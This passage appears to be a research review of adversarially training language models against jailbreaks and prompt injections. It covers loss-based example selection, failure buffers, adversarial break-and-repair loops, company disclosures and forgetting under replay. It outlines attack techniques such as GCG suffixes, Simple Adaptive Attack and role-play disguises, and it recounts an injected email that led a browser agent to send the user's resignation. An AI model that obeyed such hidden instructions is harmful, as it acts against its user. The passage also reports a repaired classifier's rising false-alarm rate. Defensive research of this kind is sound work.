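
Mindermann and colleagues simplify this further by training the second model once, on H alone. They call its loss the irreducible loss, because it estimates how much error would remain on an example even after the model had learned from other, similar data. The difference is the reducible loss. These invented values show how it sorts examples:

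| Example | Current loss | Held-out model's loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Mislabelled | 4.0 | 4.2 | −0.2 |
| Learnable but not yet learned | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.1 |

The mislabelled example ranks last by reducible loss, although it would rank first by loss alone. The held-out model can be small and fairly inaccurate, because we mainly use it to identify labels that other data cannot predict.

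In their experiments, Mindermann and colleagues trained on the top tenth of each candidate batch. The final accuracies, in percent, were:

| Dataset | Random selection | Highest loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 87 | 90 | 91 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% label noise | 85 | 28 | 91 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 54 | 42 | 61 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% label noise | 50 | 4 | 60 |
| Clothing-1M, labels from the web | 70 | 65 | 72 |

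Selecting the training examples with the highest loss helped slightly on clean CIFAR-10 but hurt badly with 10% noise. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it did worse than random selection even without added noise. Mindermann and colleagues point out that the method also favours outliers that rarely come up in testing.

### Later tests of reducible loss

Later results have been mixed. *No Train No Gain* (2023) tested reducible loss and Selective Backprop in training BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. Neither beat ordinary training given the same amount of computing time. Scoring candidates takes a lot of computation, and choosing from batches ten times the usual size made training with reducible loss take about 5.3 times as long. Mindermann and colleagues had mostly counted passes through the data, which leaves out the time spent scoring. When the BERT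 experiment also left out that time, reducible loss gave a slightly lower validation loss (2.19 against 2.21) but a lower average score on a set of language tasks (77.2 against 77.8).

In image classification, *Bandit Guided Submodular Curriculum for Adaptive Subset Selection* (2025) reports that models trained on examples selected by reducible loss reached reasonable accuracy within a few epochs, but their accuracy then stalled below that of models trained with other selection methods.

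Results from fine-tuning are closer to safety training. In *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimate reducible loss without a second model. They measure the current model's loss on an example twice, once as usual and once with a few held-out examples in the prompt, and give more weight to examples where the held-out ones lower the loss most. A GPT-4o judge compared the trained models' answers with reference answers and preferred this method to unweighted training in 61% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the model and data. The method performed about as well as the original form of reducible loss, but added about 1.5% to training time, compared with roughly 10% for the original. Zhang and colleagues trained each model once.

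Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set*, found no such gain. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks and compared methods that keep half of each batch. Average accuracy was 54.2% with the whole batch, 53.7% with selection by reducible loss, and 52.8% with selection by highest loss, which was about the same as keeping a random half. When they replaced 20% of the training answers with answers to other prompts, the mismatched examples made up 43.6% of those selected by highest loss.

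The paper's method favours examples whose updates point in the same direction as those of the other examples in the batch. It scored 56.5%, and only 3.6% of the examples it selected from the corrupted data were bad answers. These studies support avoiding highest-loss selection on noisy data much more strongly than they support any particular replacement.

Some of the replacements are also risky in safety training. Reducible loss gives low priority to outliers because they seldom appear in the held-out data, and Chen and colleagues warn that their method can give too little weight to rare sources. This may be reasonable for photographs of clothing, but an attacker can use a rare jailbreak thousands of times. If the held-out model also fails on a new kind of attack, the high loss would look like a labelling mistake. Chen and colleagues' method has trouble with duplicates too, because near-copies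 of an example count as support for one another. If the judge makes the same mistake on fifty versions of a prompt, the matching labels could be taken as evidence that the label is right.

Sujit, Nath and colleagues (2022) adapted reducible loss for replay buffers in *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss*. They set each case's priority to its loss under the current network minus its loss under a slightly older copy. They illustrated the benefit in a small grid world where one square gave a random reward. Ordinary prioritized replay kept returning to that square and failed to find the real goal within the limited training time. The new priority avoided this problem, and it also did better on average than ordinary prioritized replay across several sets of games and control tasks.

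A failure buffer could similarly prioritize each prompt by the current model's failure rate minus an earlier checkpoint's. A jailbreak that never worked on the earlier checkpoint but now works half the time would get a priority of 0.5, so this is a good way to find relapses. A prompt that the judge always misreads would get zero, but so would a jailbreak that has always worked. The buffer would therefore need another way to select attacks the defender has never learned to resist.

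### Wrong labels in a failure buffer

The judge's verdict serves as the label in a failure buffer, and it can be wrong or doubtful. The judge may misclassify an answer, for example by treating a list of phishing warning signs as instructions for phishing. The request may be ambiguous, since a question about opening a locked car could come from its owner or a thief. Or the answer may be acceptable even though the subject is sensitive, as when a story includes a robbery but gives no usable details.

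False alarms can come to dominate the buffer even when real failures are common at first, because training removes the real failures and leaves the false alarms. Suppose a team tests 10,000 prompts and the defender fails on 2,000. The judge catches all 2,000 but also wrongly flags 1% of the 8,000 safe answers, which adds 80 false alarms. Each round of training fixes 70% of the remaining real failures, and the loop removes them from the buffer. The judge keeps wrongly flagging the defender's answers to the same 80 prompts, so after three rounds the buffer holds 54 real failures and 80 false alarms.

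| Round | Real failures | False alarms | False alarms as share of buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 80 | 4% |
| 2 | 600 | 80 | 12% |
| 3 | 180 | 80 | 31% |
| 4 | 54 | 80 | 60% |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 83% |

By round five, most of the buffer consists of false alarms, even though the judge is as accurate as it was in round one. Prioritizing the hardest cases makes this worse. If the 54 real failures left in round four succeed as attacks half the time, while the judge flags the false alarms every time, sampling in proportion to failure rate would make 75% of replays false alarms.

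The remedy depends on why the judge makes mistakes. If its mistakes are random, a second test by the same judge clears nearly all of them, since 1% of 80 is less than one case. If it consistently misreads certain answers, repeating the test changes nothing, and the team needs a different judge or a person to check the cases. A rule that keeps prompts in the buffer until the judge has repeatedly passed them would keep these cases indefinitely. The cases that stay in the buffer longest are the ones most worth checking by hand, and after a few rounds there may be few enough to make this practical.

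Some methods try to separate hard examples from wrong labels automatically. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth, 2025) reverses focal loss so that the hardest examples count least. One of its loss functions ignores any example whose label has a predicted probability below a set cutoff. Training begins with an ordinary loss, because at first every example is hard for the model. In nearly all the paper's tests, these losses helped find mislabelled images better than earlier robust losses did. In a failure buffer, however, ignoring the hardest cases would also exclude the jailbreaks that work most reliably.

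Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, looked for a measure that could distinguish hard examples from mislabelled ones. They created images that were hard because their class was rare or very varied, or because they resembled another class, and they gave other images wrong labels. Only one of the measures they tested rose with label noise but not with difficulty. It was the distance between an example and the average of its labelled class in the network's internal representation, measured midway through training.

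A similar check might work on a failure buffer, since Cao and colleagues found that models' internal activity can be used to tell harmful requests from harmless ones even after refusals have weakened. A flagged prompt that looks harmless internally could be a false alarm, or it could be a harmful prompt disguised well enough to look harmless. It is therefore safer to use the check to choose cases for human review than to delete them.

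### When the hardest cases teach nothing

Even a correctly judged failure can be useless for GRPO, which learns nothing when every answer in a group gets the same reward. Suppose each answer fails independently with probability *p*. With four answers, the chance that all four fail or all four succeed is

p⁴ + (1 − p)⁴.

At p = 0.5 this is 12.5%, so seven groups in eight produce a learning signal. At p = 0.95 it is about 81%, so fewer than one in five do. An attack that has nearly stopped working, with p = 0.05, wastes just as many groups. Sampling more answers helps, but slowly for the hardest cases:

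| Failure chance | 4 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 75% | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| 95% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% |

*Chance that a group of answers gives no learning signal.*

Supervised training on a written refusal doesn't have this problem, because the model can learn from a safe answer without first producing one. In a simplified case, the defender chooses between one safe and one unsafe answer, and gives the safe one with probability *q*. The gradient towards the safe answer, with respect to the number that controls the choice, is 1 − *q* in supervised training and *q*(1 − *q*) in reinforcement learning that maximizes the average reward. The supervised gradient is twice as large at *q* = 0.5 and twenty times as large at *q* = 0.05 (0.95 compared with 0.0475).

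But supervised training also changes the model most when the label is wrong. If the judge flags a harmless request that the defender almost always answers, training on a refusal pushes the defender strongly towards refusing it. GRPO is safer in this case, provided the judge is consistent. If the judge marks every answer unsafe, the rewards are equal and the mistake has no direct effect beyond wasting compute. If it flags only some of the harmless answers, GRPO reinforces whatever the others have in common, which may be that they are shorter or more evasive.

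A judge that gives graded scores can restore some training signal when every answer is unsafe. On a scale like the one Wang and colleagues use, where 5 means full compliance, four answers might score 5, 5, 5 and 4. If lower scores earn higher rewards, GRPO can reinforce the answer that scored 4. However, the usual formula divides by the standard deviation, so that answer gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it had been the only safe answer. If the one-point difference was only noise in the judge's scoring, the defender learns from it as strongly as from a real difference.

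### Why methods disagree about the best difficulty

Recent work on reinforcement learning for language models differs on which cases to favour. Fatemi favours problems of medium difficulty, as do Baroian and Berger. Yoo and colleagues' method gives high priority to rare successes on very hard problems, and OpenAI concentrates on attacks that still work.

Part of the disagreement comes from the reward formula. Fatemi's p(1 − p) applies when GRPO only subtracts the group's average reward. Under that rule, a case that fails 95% of the time gives about a fifth as much signal as one that fails half the time. If GRPO also divides by the standard deviation and the group is large, the signal follows the square root of p(1 − p), and the harder case gives more than two fifths as much. Sampling 64 answers per visit takes sixteen times as much compute as sampling four, but a case that fails 95% of the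 time will then almost always produce both successes and failures, so a team with plenty of compute for each prompt can make good use of harder cases.

The methods also use "hard" to mean different things. GRPO has a success to reinforce if the model solves a hard problem once in eight attempts, but not if it never solves the problem. Yoo and colleagues' method can replay a rare success only after the model has produced it. Wrong labels were also much less of a concern in the mathematics experiments than they would be with a safety judge.

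Mathematics training aims to raise average accuracy, so it makes sense to skip a hopeless problem and train on a learnable one. In safety training, a jailbreak that always works is more urgent to fix than one that works half the time, even though the model learns less from it under GRPO. A safety loop can therefore use the failure rate to set both the priority and the training method. For attacks that always succeed, the loop can train on written refusals after a person has checked the attacks.

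## How do safety-training systems store and reuse attacks that worked?

Most systems that train language models on discovered attacks work in rounds, and few rank the attacks by difficulty. The systems differ mainly in which attacks they carry forward to the next round. Some keep every attack they have found, while others keep only the latest ones and rely on the model's weights to retain what it learned from earlier attacks.

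### The first break-and-repair rounds

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues had crowdworkers attack a classifier that decides whether a chat message is offensive. The researchers first trained the classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The crowdworkers then wrote messages that they considered offensive but that the classifier marked as safe. The researchers collected 1,000 of these, added nine harmless messages for each, trained a new classifier and gave it to the crowdworkers to attack. They collected three rounds of attacks this way.

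Each new classifier was trained on the Wikipedia comments and the attacks from every round so far. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the newest classifier and the original one. The crowdworkers found it harder to fool the classifiers with each round. They could earn up to five points per session, with two tries at each, and their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

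The table gives each classifier's F1 score for offensive messages, which is out of 100 and penalizes both missed offensive messages and false alarms. The last column shows a control classifier trained on 3,000 offensive messages that crowdworkers wrote without trying to fool a classifier.

| Test messages | Original | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
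| Round 1 attacks | 0 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 | 68.6 |
| Round 2 attacks | 0 | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 | 31.8 |
| Round 3 attacks | 0 | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 | 13.7 |
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 | 82.1 |

The zeros follow from the collection rule, which accepted only messages those classifiers missed. The control did much worse on the later attacks, so the improvement came from the kind of data, not only the amount. The final classifier also kept nearly all the earlier gains, losing 0.8 points on the first round's attacks and 2.3 on the second's. Dinan and colleagues didn't train a version on the newest round alone, so their results can't show how much keeping the old attacks helped preserve those gains.

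Keeping old data didn't guarantee progress on every case. The second classifier missed all of the third round's attacks, while the first caught some of them, even though the second had trained on all of the first's data and more. On Wikipedia comments, the repairs also raised the share of flagged comments that were actually harmless from 15% to 29%, which is the classifier's equivalent of over-refusal.

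The crowdworkers' task then became easier again when they could reply within a conversation. Their average score rose to 2.89 because a remark can be harmless alone but hurtful in context, and three rounds of stored single messages had not prepared the classifier for this. For example, when someone said they loved to read, one worker replied, "reading the menu doesnt count".

### Automated rounds without a lasting store

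In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) replaced the crowdworkers with a language model. Their attacker and defender both began as LLaMA models with 65 billion parameters, and people wrote about 1,700 harmful prompts to get the attacker started. In each round, the attacker takes a prompt that worked in the previous round and writes similar ones. The defender answers them, and two reward models, trained to grade answers, score each answer for safety and helpfulness.

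The scores determine which model trains on the exchange. If the answer is unsafe, the system adds the prompt to its set of successful attacks. The attacker trains on pairs, each made up of a successful prompt and the older prompt it came from, and uses the successful prompts as starting points for the next round. If the answer is both safe and helpful, the defender trains on the prompt and its own answer.

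A prompt that breaks the defender doesn't usually become training data for the defender, because there is no safe answer to pair with it. It affects the defender indirectly, by leading to similar prompts in the next round. Ge and colleagues made partial exceptions in two rounds. In the first, they also collected answers that the defender wrote after reading an added safety instruction. In the last, they sampled several answers to each prompt and kept a good one if there was one.

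MART does not accumulate successful attacks across rounds. The attacker starts each round from the previous round's successes. The defender continues training from its latest weights on the current round's prompts, so only those weights carry over what it learned earlier.

On a fixed set of harmful prompts that the researchers kept out of training, the share of unsafe answers fell from 31.4% to 15.4%, 10.1%, 5.9% and 4.8% over four rounds. On a second, public set, it fell from 26.7% to 6.9%. Neither test showed a general relapse, but they did not measure whether the specific attacks from round one still failed in round four. The size of the improvement depends on the judge. Unsafe answers on the first set fell by 84.7% according to the reward model that had selected the training answers, while human raters found a 53.7% reduction, from 17.2% unsafe answers to 8.0%.

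Ge and colleagues stopped after the fourth round, when only about 10% of new attacks produced an unsafe answer and it had become hard to collect enough training data for another round. Storing earlier successful attacks would have given the attacker more starting points, although many of those prompts would no longer have worked.

### Retraining from the original model

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, keep both successful and failed attacks, in separate stores with separate uses. Their defender is a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that other researchers had already hardened against jailbreaks. The attacker is a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One iteration of the system works as follows:

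1. In a warm-up before the first iteration, GPT-4o extracts attack strategies from ten research papers on jailbreaks. The attacker uses them to write prompts for goals from a pool of 4,000 harmful requests.
2. The defender answers, and two judge models grade the answer. An attack succeeds only if both find the answer unsafe. The system records the goal, strategy, prompt and answer in the store for successes or the store for failures.
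3. The attacker reads the record of a failed attack, analyses why it failed, and writes a new strategy and prompt for the same goal. It makes eight attempts per goal on the first pass and one on each later pass. Successful attempts go into the success store, and failed ones lengthen the goal's record so that the attacker can learn from them next time.
4. The search ends after five passes, or earlier if the attacker has broken 95% of the goals. The attacker trains on the success store halfway through the search and again at the end.
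5. A separate model writes a refusal for each successful attack. The defender trains on these refusals, together with 20,000 ordinary conversations and a set of prompts designed to discourage over-refusal.

In this system, the success store serves as the failure buffer because it holds the prompts on which the defender failed. It assigns them no priorities and has no rule for removing them.

In the fifth step, training starts again from the original defender and uses all the successful attacks collected. Wang, Qin and colleagues chose this to reduce forgetting. When the stage-play and translation jailbreaks are in the same training run, learning to resist one can't overwrite an earlier repair of the other. The two could still interfere with each other, and each retraining takes more compute as the store of attacks grows. The paper doesn't compare this approach with continued training from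 the latest defender, and its two iterations leave little time for forgetting to appear. The researchers warn that more iterations may cause forgetting.

Fictional scenarios and role play made up about a quarter of the successful attacks in the first iteration but less than 5% in the second, where technical or hypothetical wording had taken their place. Forgetting is a concern because training a defender only on the second iteration's attacks would have included very few role-play examples.

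Wang, Qin and colleagues tested the models on 100 goals they had kept out of training. They counted a goal as broken if any of eight prompts worked, which makes the rates look high. An attacker whose prompts each had an independent 15% chance of success would break 73% of goals on this measure.

| Defender | Attacker | Goals broken |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 55% |
| Original | After iteration 1 | 73% |
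| After iteration 1 | After iteration 1 | 4% |
| After iteration 1 | After iteration 2 | 9% |
| After iteration 2 | After iteration 2 | 7% |

The drop in the attacker's success rate from 73% to 4% is large, but the design makes a drop likely. Both models trained on the same store of successful attacks, the attacker to write similar prompts and the defender to refuse them. The test used new goals but probably many of the same strategies. In the second iteration, the attacker's rate rose from 4% to 9%, and retraining brought it down to 7%. That last drop is two goals out of 100, which chance could easily explain.

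Attacks that played no part in the warm-up are a harder test. Wang, Qin and colleagues tried five, but four of them worked less than 4% of the time on the original defender, so there was little to improve. The fifth, Simple Adaptive Attack, combines a jailbreak template with a random search for extra text that makes the model more likely to begin its reply with a word such as "Sure". Its success rate fell from 100% on the original defender to 96% after one iteration and 38% after two. These figures come from a rule-based judge. A language-model judge rated most of the same attacks on the original defender as failures, so the true starting rate may be much lower than 100%.

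The defender's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, fell from 75.4% to 69.5% and then to 68.5%. The ordinary conversations in the training data did not prevent this loss. The defender's average over eleven tests of general ability stayed at about 56%, largely because one coding score rose from 28.7% to 42.7%, so the average does not show the sizeable loss in mathematics.

### A pool that removes solved cases

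Safety Self-Play, which Wang, Wang and colleagues describe in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, comes closer to prioritized replay. It mixes replayed cases with new ones throughout training instead of waiting until the end of a round.

The judge's score, from 1 (safest) to 5, sets the rewards for the model's two roles. The defender receives (5 − score) / 4, and the attacker receives 1 minus that amount. When a role's reward falls below 0.5, the system stores the case in that role's half of the pool.

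| Judge's score | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward | What the pool stores | Successful attack in the final tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Goal, for the attacker | No |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Goal, for the attacker | No |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Nothing | Yes |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Prompt, for the defender | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | Prompt, for the defender | Yes |

The third row shows a mismatch between training and testing. The final tests count an answer with a score of 3 as a successful attack, but the pool doesn't store the prompt that produced it. A prompt already in the defender's half also leaves the pool if the next answer to it scores 3, so the system can treat an attack as solved when the final tests would still count it as successful.

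Replay begins once each half holds more than one batch, which is eight cases. The system then gives each stored case a priority of

(1 − r) + c √(ln N / (n + 1)),

where *r* is the reward from the last time the system tested the case, *n* is the number of times it has replayed the case, and *c* is √2. The first part favours cases on which the model did badly. The second is a bonus for cases that it has seldom replayed. This is an upper confidence bound, or UCB, a standard way to divide effort between options that look good and options that remain uncertain. The paper defines N as the number of cases in that half of the pool in one place and as the total number of replays in another.

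Each half of the pool levelled off at about 80 cases. With N = 80, four prompts in the defender's half might have these priorities:

| Last judge's score | Times replayed | 1 − r | Bonus | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.75 | 2.96 | 3.71 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.09 | 3.09 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.48 | 2.23 |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.99 |

The prompt at the bottom has broken the defender completely, and eight replays haven't fixed the failure, yet it has the lowest priority. This happens because the pool contains only cases with rewards below 0.5. If the judge gives whole-number scores, *r* is either 0 or 0.25, so difficulty can change the priority by at most 0.25, while a case's first replay lowers its bonus by 0.87. The rule therefore mostly rotates through the pool, starting with the cases it has replayed least. Using the total number of replays for N, for example 1,000, would raise the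 bonuses but leave these four prompts in the same order.

This differs from the paper's description of a rule that concentrates on hard failures, and it may be an advantage. Rotation prevents a few cases from dominating the batch, which was a weakness of purely error-based replay on Atari. It also limits the damage from a prompt that the judge always scores wrongly, because that prompt's priority falls each time it comes up.

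Safety Self-Play removes a case from the defender's half of the pool once its reward reaches 0.5, and keeps no lasting record of it. Over time, newer cases replace all but a few from early training. Wang, Wang and colleagues take this as proof that the model solves its old problems, but a case can leave after one lucky answer, and the system never tests it again unless the attacker rediscovers it.

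### How much replay adds

Wang, Wang and colleagues trained three versions of each of four models: one with the full system, one with uniform sampling from the pool, and one without replay. They attacked each version with six published methods. The averages below weight the six success rates equally.

| Model | No replay | Uniform replay | Replay with the UCB rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.1% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
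| Vicuna-7B | 9.4% | 8.4% | 6.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 4.6% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| Mistral3-8B | 6.5% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

Uniform replay lowered the average by between 0.6 and 1.0 points on every model. The UCB rule lowered it by about two more points on three of them, but by only 0.3 on Mistral. GCG is an attack that adds an optimized string of text to a harmful request. On Qwen, its success rate was 85.2% without any defence, 4.7% with self-play but no replay, 3.8% with uniform replay and 1.7% with the full system, so self-play accounted for most of the improvement and replay for the last 3 points.

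The UCB rule didn't help in every test. On Vicuna, GCG attacks succeeded 8.7% of the time with uniform replay and 8.8% with the UCB rule. Uniform replay was also slightly better against three attacks on Mistral, although the paper's text describes the full system as best in every case.

The figures are averages over three training runs, but the paper doesn't report how much the runs differed, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller gaps are real. The Vicuna results are also inconsistent. Simple Adaptive Attack succeeds against the full system 5.1% of the time in the main results, but 10.1% of the time in the comparison with the version without replay. The 6.5% average above uses the higher figure, and would be 5.7% with the lower one.

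Two features of the experiment make the benefit of replay harder to interpret. Replayed cases enlarge each training batch, so the version without replay learned from fewer examples, and the paper describes no adjustment for this. The experiment also removes both halves of the pool together, so some of the gain could come from the attacker practising on difficult goals, which gives the defender better training, rather than from the defender revisiting its own failures. Removing one half at a time would separate these effects.

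The paper also presents training curves as evidence that replay prevents forgetting. The two roles' rewards mirror each other as they fluctuate around 0.5 without the pool, but both tend to rise when it is used. Because the two rewards for any single exchange always add up to 1, they can rise together only if the curves average over different exchanges for the two roles, as they would if they included replayed cases. Rising rewards on cases chosen for replay show that the model is solving those cases, but not whether attacks no longer in the pool would still fail.

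### What AI companies disclose

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all described training their models on attacks, mainly prompt injections. Their accounts are much more detailed about how they find attacks than about how long they keep them.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind paired successful attacks with safe answers and used them to train Gemini 2.5. According to Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), an automated attacker wrote injections designed to extract sensitive information, and the training taught the model to ignore them and complete the user's original request. This resembles the defender's step in Lifelong Safety Alignment, except that the safe answer is a completed task rather than a refusal.

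The success rate of 1,799 old attack prompts fell from 92% to 18%. In one scenario, however, a new attack that adapted to the model reached a 94.6% success rate. Developers who retested only their stored prompts would have missed this weakness.

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) gives the fullest account of how attacks are stored. Google collects attacks from its own human testers, automated tools, outside researchers who earn rewards for reporting them, and public disclosures. Staff reproduce each new attack, check that it isn't a duplicate, and file it in a central catalogue by technique or type of harm. A separate system then generates variants of the attack. Google uses these variants to retrain its detection models and to harden Gemini.

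This catalogue addresses some of the problems in automated loops. Reproducing an attack filters out some false alarms, and checking for duplicates stops one trick from filling the catalogue. Drawing on several sources makes it depend less on what a single attacker can find. But Gavish doesn't explain whether attacks ever leave the catalogue, which ones get priority, or what share of the training data comes from old attacks.

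Google divides the variants into training and validation sets so that it can test its detection models on examples they haven't seen. If variants of the same attack end up in both sets, a good validation score may show only that the detector recognizes examples very similar to those it was trained on. Assigning each original attack and all its variants to one set would avoid this problem, but Gavish doesn't specify how Google makes the split.

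In OpenAI's example of an attack passing through its loop, its automated attacker placed a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the browser agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to their chief executive instead. OpenAI used the attack to strengthen the agent's defences. Automated testing of this kind also led OpenAI to train a new version of the agent and release it to all users of its Atlas browser. The company also feeds techniques seen in real attacks into the loop.

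In its December 2025 account, OpenAI does not say what happens to an attack after the agent learns to resist it. OpenAI could delete the attack, keep it as a regression test or continue to train on a small number of such cases. The risk of the agent forgetting how to resist the attack would differ greatly between these options.

In a November 2025 post on its browser extension, Anthropic describes using reinforcement learning to reward Claude for refusing instructions hidden in simulated web pages. It doesn't say whether it stores successful attacks or reuses them in later training. It does reuse known attacks in testing, where an automated attacker tries and combines techniques that have worked before. With 100 attempts in each test environment, this attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% of the time with the extension's other safeguards active. If training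 included the same techniques, these rates may understate the risk from techniques Anthropic hasn't yet found.

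## Do defended models forget earlier attacks, and does replay prevent it?

Results for most training loops come from standard benchmarks, which can't show whether a defender still resists attacks from early in its training. Yu and colleagues tested this for DACE. Without replay, early attacks worked about three times as often against the final defender. Forgetting is the most likely explanation for much of this gap, although the defender may never have learned to resist some of those attacks.

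### Catastrophic forgetting and rehearsal

Catastrophic forgetting happens because a neural network uses the same weights for everything it learns, and the objective for a new task doesn't protect older skills. Replay, also called rehearsal, mixes some data from old tasks into the new training so that the objective includes those tasks again.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a very small language model on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. Accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as the model learned new ones. The researchers then repeated the sequence, but before each new task they froze a copy of the model and used it to generate examples of the earlier tasks. When they included these examples in the training data, the model forgot nothing.

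How much old data a model needs depends on what it has to retain. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, found that replacing as little as 1% of the fine-tuning data with pretraining text stopped a model from forgetting its pretraining data. So little may be enough because almost any ordinary text exercises general knowledge of language.

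Retaining specific facts takes more replay. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a model learned six sets of 500 sentences, one after another. Without replay, it ended with 58% of its original recall of the fifth set, 35% of the third and 19% of the first. When half of each round's training material came from earlier sets, it kept about 85% of its recall of the first set and more than 90% of the others. Replay reduced new learning at first, lowering the share of the second set that the model learned from 45.8% to 38.1%. As the sets accumulated, each old sentence also came up less often, from about twelve times while the model learned the second set to about twice during the sixth.

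Other results fall between these two. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), including two old examples in each batch of 32 protected a reasoning model during gentle further training, but only reduced the damage from harsher training. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) reports that, with the total number of training examples fixed, replay reduced forgetting but also made the model improve less on the new task, a set of medical exam questions.

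It isn't clear which of these cases a repaired jailbreak resembles. If the defender has learned to look past disguises in general, replaying a few old prompts might maintain that habit. If it has learned to recognize each disguise separately, it needs to rehearse each one, and with a fixed number of replays per step, each will be replayed less often as the buffer grows.

### Measuring forgetting in a defender

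Yu and colleagues measure forgetting with a statistic, F, that averages the change in success rate over a fixed set of old attacks. They use a fixed set because the attacker also changes during training, so if its current attacks succeed more often, that could mean the attacker has improved. When the same old prompts succeed more often, the change must come from the defender.

The mean can hide relapses. Suppose three old attacks succeed 60%, 40% and 20% of the time at step 100, and 10%, 50% and 60% of the time at step 300. The changes are −50, +10 and +40 points, so F is zero even though two of the three attacks now work better. Developers who use F should also count the attacks that have become more effective.

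Developers also have to measure an attack's initial success rate accurately. An attack that works three times in ten can enter the archive after a single success. If developers record its success rate as 100%, an unchanged defender will appear to have improved by 70 percentage points on the next accurate test. To avoid this, they need to save the old defender and sample new answers from it.

### Old attacks against the final defender

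DACE builds on *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026), a training loop without replay. *MAGIC* alternates between training an attacker and a separate defender, both with GRPO. The attacker rewrites harmful and harmless requests, and the defender learns to refuse the harmful ones and answer the harmless ones. In DACE, Yu and colleagues added a grid of attack types, a reward for attacks that cover the grid more evenly, and a replay pool.

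At each defender step, DACE combines 64 new attacks with 32 old ones from the pool, so a third of the defender's training prompts are old attacks. The defender writes four answers to each prompt. Adding the old attacks increases the number of answers by about 50% in the defender's half of training and by about 25% in the whole loop.

Yu and colleagues trained several versions of the system on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, for 300 steps. From each run's archive, they then took 4,000 attacks from around step 100, 4,000 from around step 200 and 4,000 from around step 300, and tried them all on that run's final defender. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

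| Version | Attacks from step 100 | Attacks from step 200 | Attacks from step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 7.3% | 7.8% | 8.1% |
| No replay pool | 24.5% | 20.1% | 12.8% |
| No coverage reward | 9.4% | 11.2% | 11.7% |
| No attacker warm-up | 9.7% | 9.7% | 10.1% |

Without replay, the oldest attacks succeed 17.2 points more often than they do against the full system, while recent attacks succeed 4.6 points more often. A defender that was simply weaker should be more vulnerable to both, so about 12.6 points of the larger gap depend on the attacks' age. Within the run without replay, step-100 attacks succeed 11.7 points more often than step-300 attacks, whereas within the full system they succeed 0.8 points less often.

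This pattern is more striking because attacks enter the archive by beating the current defender. A step-300 attack beat a defender almost identical to the final one, while a step-100 attack beat only a less trained defender. Without forgetting, recent attacks should therefore work at least as well as old ones. They do in all three versions with a replay pool, but not in the version without one. *In-Cell Learning* shows the same relationship with age, since its model lost most of what it had learned earliest.

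### Forgotten, or never learned?

A high success rate at the end of training doesn't prove that the defender once resisted these attacks. DACE archives successful attacks from both the attacker's and the defender's training steps, but the defender trains on those from the attacker's steps only if the pool replays them. Without a pool, the defender might never have learned to resist many of the step-100 attacks, and training might then have moved on to other kinds.

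Testing intermediate defenders would distinguish these explanations. If attacks from step 100 succeed 40% of the time at step 100, 5% at step 150 and 25% at step 300, the defender learned to resist them and then forgot. If the rate drifts from 40% to 25% without dipping lower, the defender never fully learned to resist them. Yu and colleagues report only the step-300 measurement.

They also don't report how often the attacks worked when they entered the archive, so readers can't calculate F. A single success against the defender is weak evidence of an attack's usual success rate. Even the step-300 attacks, which had just beaten nearly the same defender, succeeded only 12.8% of the time when retested. If the step-100 attacks originally worked 60% of the time, F for the run without replay would be −35.5 points, which is not forgetting by Yu and colleagues' definition. If they originally worked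 15% of the time, F would be +9.5 points.

The attacks also differ between the two runs, because removing the pool changes the defender, which changes what the attacker learns. One set of step-100 attacks may therefore be harder than the other. Testing both final defenders on both sets would remove this problem.

The full system has another advantage because its defender trained on some of the test attacks, though it didn't have time to train on them all. If the attacker and defender share the steps equally, as DACE's schedule implies, the defender has about 100 steps left after step 100. At 32 replays per step, that is about 3,200 replays, spread over an archive that keeps changing. The 7.3% must therefore cover both attacks the defender trained on and attacks it didn't. Keeping a random half of the archive out of replay would test whether training on some old attacks protects against the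 rest.

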